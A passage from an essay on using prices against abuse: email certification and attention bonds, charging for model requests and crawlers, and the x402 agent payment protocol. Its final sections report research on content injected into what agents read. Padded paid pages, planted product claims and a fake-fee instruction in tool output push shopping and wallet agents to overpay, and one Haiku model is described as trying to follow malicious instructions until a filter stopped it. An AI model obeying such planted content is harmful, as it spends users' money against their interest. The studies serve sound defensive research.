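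Comcast, Verizon and other internet providers joined later, but Yahoo ended preferential delivery in February 2010. *Yahoo stops offering preferred delivery to Goodmail certified email* (Word to the Wise, 2010) reports that someone at Yahoo said the company wanted more control over its incoming mail. Goodmail then tried to sell itself, but its head, Dreymann, told Netimperative that the buyer withdrew at the last minute. Goodmail closed in February 2011.

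Atkins (2011), in *Goodmail Shutting Down*, argued that Goodmail's certification wasn't worth the price because most companies that sent good mail were already reaching the inbox. Some of Goodmail's partners had struggled to get customers to adopt it even when it was free.

Goodmail's fee came to $2,500 per million messages, far more than the $7.86 per million that Storm's campaign earned. But spammers could keep sending ordinary email without paying, so the trial showed only that legitimate senders wouldn't pay much for better delivery. It did not test whether a compulsory charge would stop spam.

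### Would bonds have worked for email?

John Levine objected to bonds in *Attention Bonds* (2008), a post on the blog Internet and e-mail policy and practice, partly because of the cost of handling so many payments. PayPal processed about 500,000 payments a day. Levine estimated that if one email in a hundred involved a bond, the system would need to handle about a thousand times as many. It would also have to check and reject fake bonds from spammers.

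Buying tickets in advance would make this much cheaper, since banks would handle only top-ups and withdrawals. The ticket server would still have to check every message, but each check would be just a lookup, much like checking a stamp against Hashcash's record of used ones.

Levine also worried about people in poor countries, for whom a $2 bond could be a large part of a week's spending money. A smaller bond mostly solves that. A student in Nepal who wrote to one stranger a day and lost one 5-cent bond in 50 would lose about 37 cents a year. But recipients set the size of the bond, and even a small one shuts out anyone without a bank account or other way to pay online. Mailing lists should have less trouble with bonds than with Goodmail's fee, because subscribers can approve the list when they join.

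A bond requirement would be hard to introduce, because anyone who demanded bonds before most senders could post them would miss nearly all mail from strangers. Recipients could instead run unbonded messages through an ordinary spam filter, but then spammers wouldn't need to post bonds either. Google and Yahoo later made authentication compulsory for bulk senders, but authentication doesn't put money at risk with every message.

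Hijacked computers are the most serious problem. Lim (2008), in *Zombies May Mean Attention Bonds Will Not Cure Spam*, warned that they might make attention bonds infeasible. If a computer's owner keeps $5 in an account for bonds, a spammer who hijacks it can send 100 messages before the money runs out. The hijacked computers that Laurie and Clayton studied sent 21,000 a day, so the $5 balance would limit a spammer much more than most puzzles could.

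However, the spammer could earn the full $5 by sending the 100 messages to accounts they control and keeping the bonds. At Storm's rate, the same messages sent as ordinary spam would earn a third of a cent. According to the Conversable Economist blog, Justin Rao and David Reiley, whose estimate of spam's costs appears earlier, expected that paying recipients would encourage spammers to hijack accounts and collect the money. Tickets that only the sender can recover would remove this incentive, although the account's owner would still lose the tickets the spammer used.

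Rao and Reiley were lukewarm about charging senders, partly because email wasn't linked to a payment system. They preferred pressure on the banks that handled spammers' sales, or even a task force to "spam the spammers" and raise their costs. They also cautioned that proposals for solving the spam problem may ignore spammers' ability to adapt.

Spammers had already learned to pose as satisfied recipients. In four months of Yahoo data from 2009, users who had never marked anything as spam cast 63% of the "not spam" votes. Under attention bonds, spammers would have earned money by posing as recipients.

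### When the price covers the cost

An attacker who sends wasteful requests to a model provider through their own account pays for them, so the provider loses nothing as long as the price covers its costs. But if the provider bills at the end of the month, a customer with a false name or stolen card can run up charges and disappear. Prepaid credit limits this risk because service stops when the balance reaches zero. Verifying the payment method also makes it harder to open many accounts. A stolen card may still pass verification, though, and the provider can lose the money later if the cardholder disputes the charge.

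The owner of a public agent could charge visitors too. If a request costs the owner m and the visitor pays P, the owner's loss is

L = m − P

When P is at least m, the owner loses nothing. An attack is profitable only if v·L > c, which can't hold here because the attacker has no loss to profit from and must pay P.

Charging works only if the price rises with the cost of each request. An owner who charges 20 cents per session covers the 17-cent web search in the first section, but loses $2.24 on the 20-call session that cost $2.44. Charging by the token fixes this, although visitors can't know the price in advance. The owner could instead take a deposit equal to the session's spending cap and refund whatever the session doesn't use.

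If the owner runs the model on their own hardware and charges only for the electricity, a rival could buy up the capacity cheaply. To prevent this, the price would have to rise with demand, just as Tor's puzzles get harder under load.

Many public chatbots are free because their owners want to attract customers. A shop could keep its chatbot free for honest visitors by taking a 10-cent deposit and returning it unless the visitor abused the service. But the shop would both decide what counted as abuse and keep the forfeited deposits, the same conflict of interest that recipients have with attention bonds. Many customers would also leave rather than enter payment details to ask when a parcel will arrive.

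### Charging crawlers

Websites have begun to charge AI companies for access. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July 2025 Cloudflare, which carries more than 16% of internet traffic, began blocking AI crawlers unless a site's owner allowed them. It also introduced "pay-per-crawl", which lets owners sell access. Publishers had a commercial reason to want this, since by mid-2025 Anthropic's crawler was fetching 73,000 pages for every visitor it sent back to a website.

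Even a small charge would cost a crawler far more than a puzzle does. At a tenth of a cent per page, a million pages would cost $1,000, compared with 83 cents for solving Anubis's puzzles at four zeros. Most pages cost well under a tenth of a cent to serve, so the charge would also pay the site for its content.

Charging crawlers depends on recognising them, and many already disguise themselves. A crawler that passes for a person's browser pays nothing. Cloudflare's share of traffic shows how many sites could use the charging system, but not how many crawlers pay.

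Bandara and colleagues oppose charging for every request. They argue that an agent working for a person should have the same access as that person, with rate limits on free content and subscriptions measured in tokens for paid content. This would be fairer to ordinary users, but free access would again let an attacker with many identities run up costs without paying.

### Payments between programs

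The x402 protocol, originally from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, lets programs pay for individual requests. It is named after a long-unused web status code, 402, which means "Payment Required". *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) and *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (2026) describe how it works:

1. An agent requests something, such as a search, and the server replies with code 402 and its payment terms.
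2. The agent signs a transfer, usually in USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar, and sends the request again with the signed payment.
3. The server asks an intermediary, called a facilitator, to check the payment and record it on a blockchain, a shared public ledger.
4. The server delivers the result.

A search service could use this to charge a cent per search without opening accounts for its customers. If customers paid by card, the fixed fee alone could be more than a cent.

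Several large companies support x402. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026) lists AWS Bedrock, Stripe and Cloudflare's agent software, and cites a count of about 130 million transactions by May 2026. In October 2026, Grigera Naón reported in *AI agents are on a shopping spree* that the analysis firm Chainalysis had counted more than 138 million payments on a single blockchain, Base.

These counts are poor evidence of real use. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, point out that anyone who benefits from a high count can inflate it almost for free. The facilitator covers the blockchain's transaction fee, and nothing on the blockchain shows who controls a payment, so one person can send the same money back and forth between two wallets. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* found that payments made without x402 can look identical to x402 payments on the blockchain,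 so the counts may include those too.

The amount of money is more informative. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* gives an adjusted total of $15.0 million over 109.6 million transactions since the launch in May 2025. That averages about 14 cents per transaction, although Visa, which contributed to a competing protocol, describes the average payment as a fraction of a cent. The $15 million total is small for a system with such prominent supporters. The 130 million transactions work out to about 350,000 a day in the first year, fewer than PayPal handled when Levine thought PayPal was far too small for email.

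The facilitator could become a target itself. If it pays the fee for every transfer, an attacker could make it settle large numbers of tiny payments between the attacker's own wallets.

### Paying the attacker

Charging for requests doesn't stop attacks delivered through the content an agent reads, because the victim's agent makes the requests. If the agent can pay, a malicious service can charge it for every padded page.

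This makes the attack much more profitable, because an x402 payment goes to whoever controls the service. For that part of the loss, v is close to 1, compared with 0.01 for spam. Suppose an attacker takes over a document service for $1,000, charges a cent per page and gets each agent to request 20 pages. The attacker earns 20 cents per session and breaks even after 5,000 sessions, compared with about 122,000 at spam's rate of return.

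A registry could require tool publishers to leave a deposit, which it would use to compensate victims. This might deter someone who publishes a malicious tool under their own name. But an attacker who hijacks an honest publisher's service would be risking the publisher's money.

*Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* describes how attackers can also manipulate the way agents find services, so that agents choose malicious services that the attackers run and charge for.

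In tests, sellers have persuaded shopping agents to overpay without giving them obvious commands. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, tested agents that used AP2, Google's protocol for purchases by agents. Adding a single factual claim to a listing, about stock or the product's lineage, made the agent switch from a cheaper item to a more expensive one in 73.3% of trials. The purchases still passed all the protocol's checks, because AP2 verifies the signatures on a purchase and doesn't assess the decision behind it. These trials used the small Gemini Flash-Lite models that AP2's sample agents use by default, but the same weakness appeared in 17 Google models.

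In *AgentLAB* (2026), persuasive text planted in search results and product pages had a similar effect. Agents otherwise chose products priced close to the cheapest suitable one, but the planted text moved them to products two to three times as expensive. In one example, the agent bought a $49.99 shirt even though it had seen one for $13.71.

In the simulated market of *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted manipulation by dishonest sellers. The small models GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B were much more vulnerable, even to ordinary sales tactics such as appeals to authority.

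Newer models also resisted most of the traps in *Proof-Gated Signing* (2026), which gave Claude Opus 5.5 and a Claude Haiku model control of a cryptocurrency wallet. Both ignored a fake invoice. When a tool's output told them to pay a false fee, Opus completed the task without paying and Haiku refused the task. Haiku said it tried to follow two other malicious instructions, but a safety filter in the surrounding software stopped it. The test had only 20 sessions, and the agents knew they were on a test network, which may have made them more careful.

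A shopping agent can reject a false invoice more easily than a claim that one product is better than another, because it has to take product claims into account. Owners can limit the damage by giving the agent a small prepaid balance and capping what it may pay each seller. Louck and colleagues' defence has the user confirm any spending not already authorised. That is reasonable for a $50 shirt, but few people would want to approve 20 payments of a cent each.
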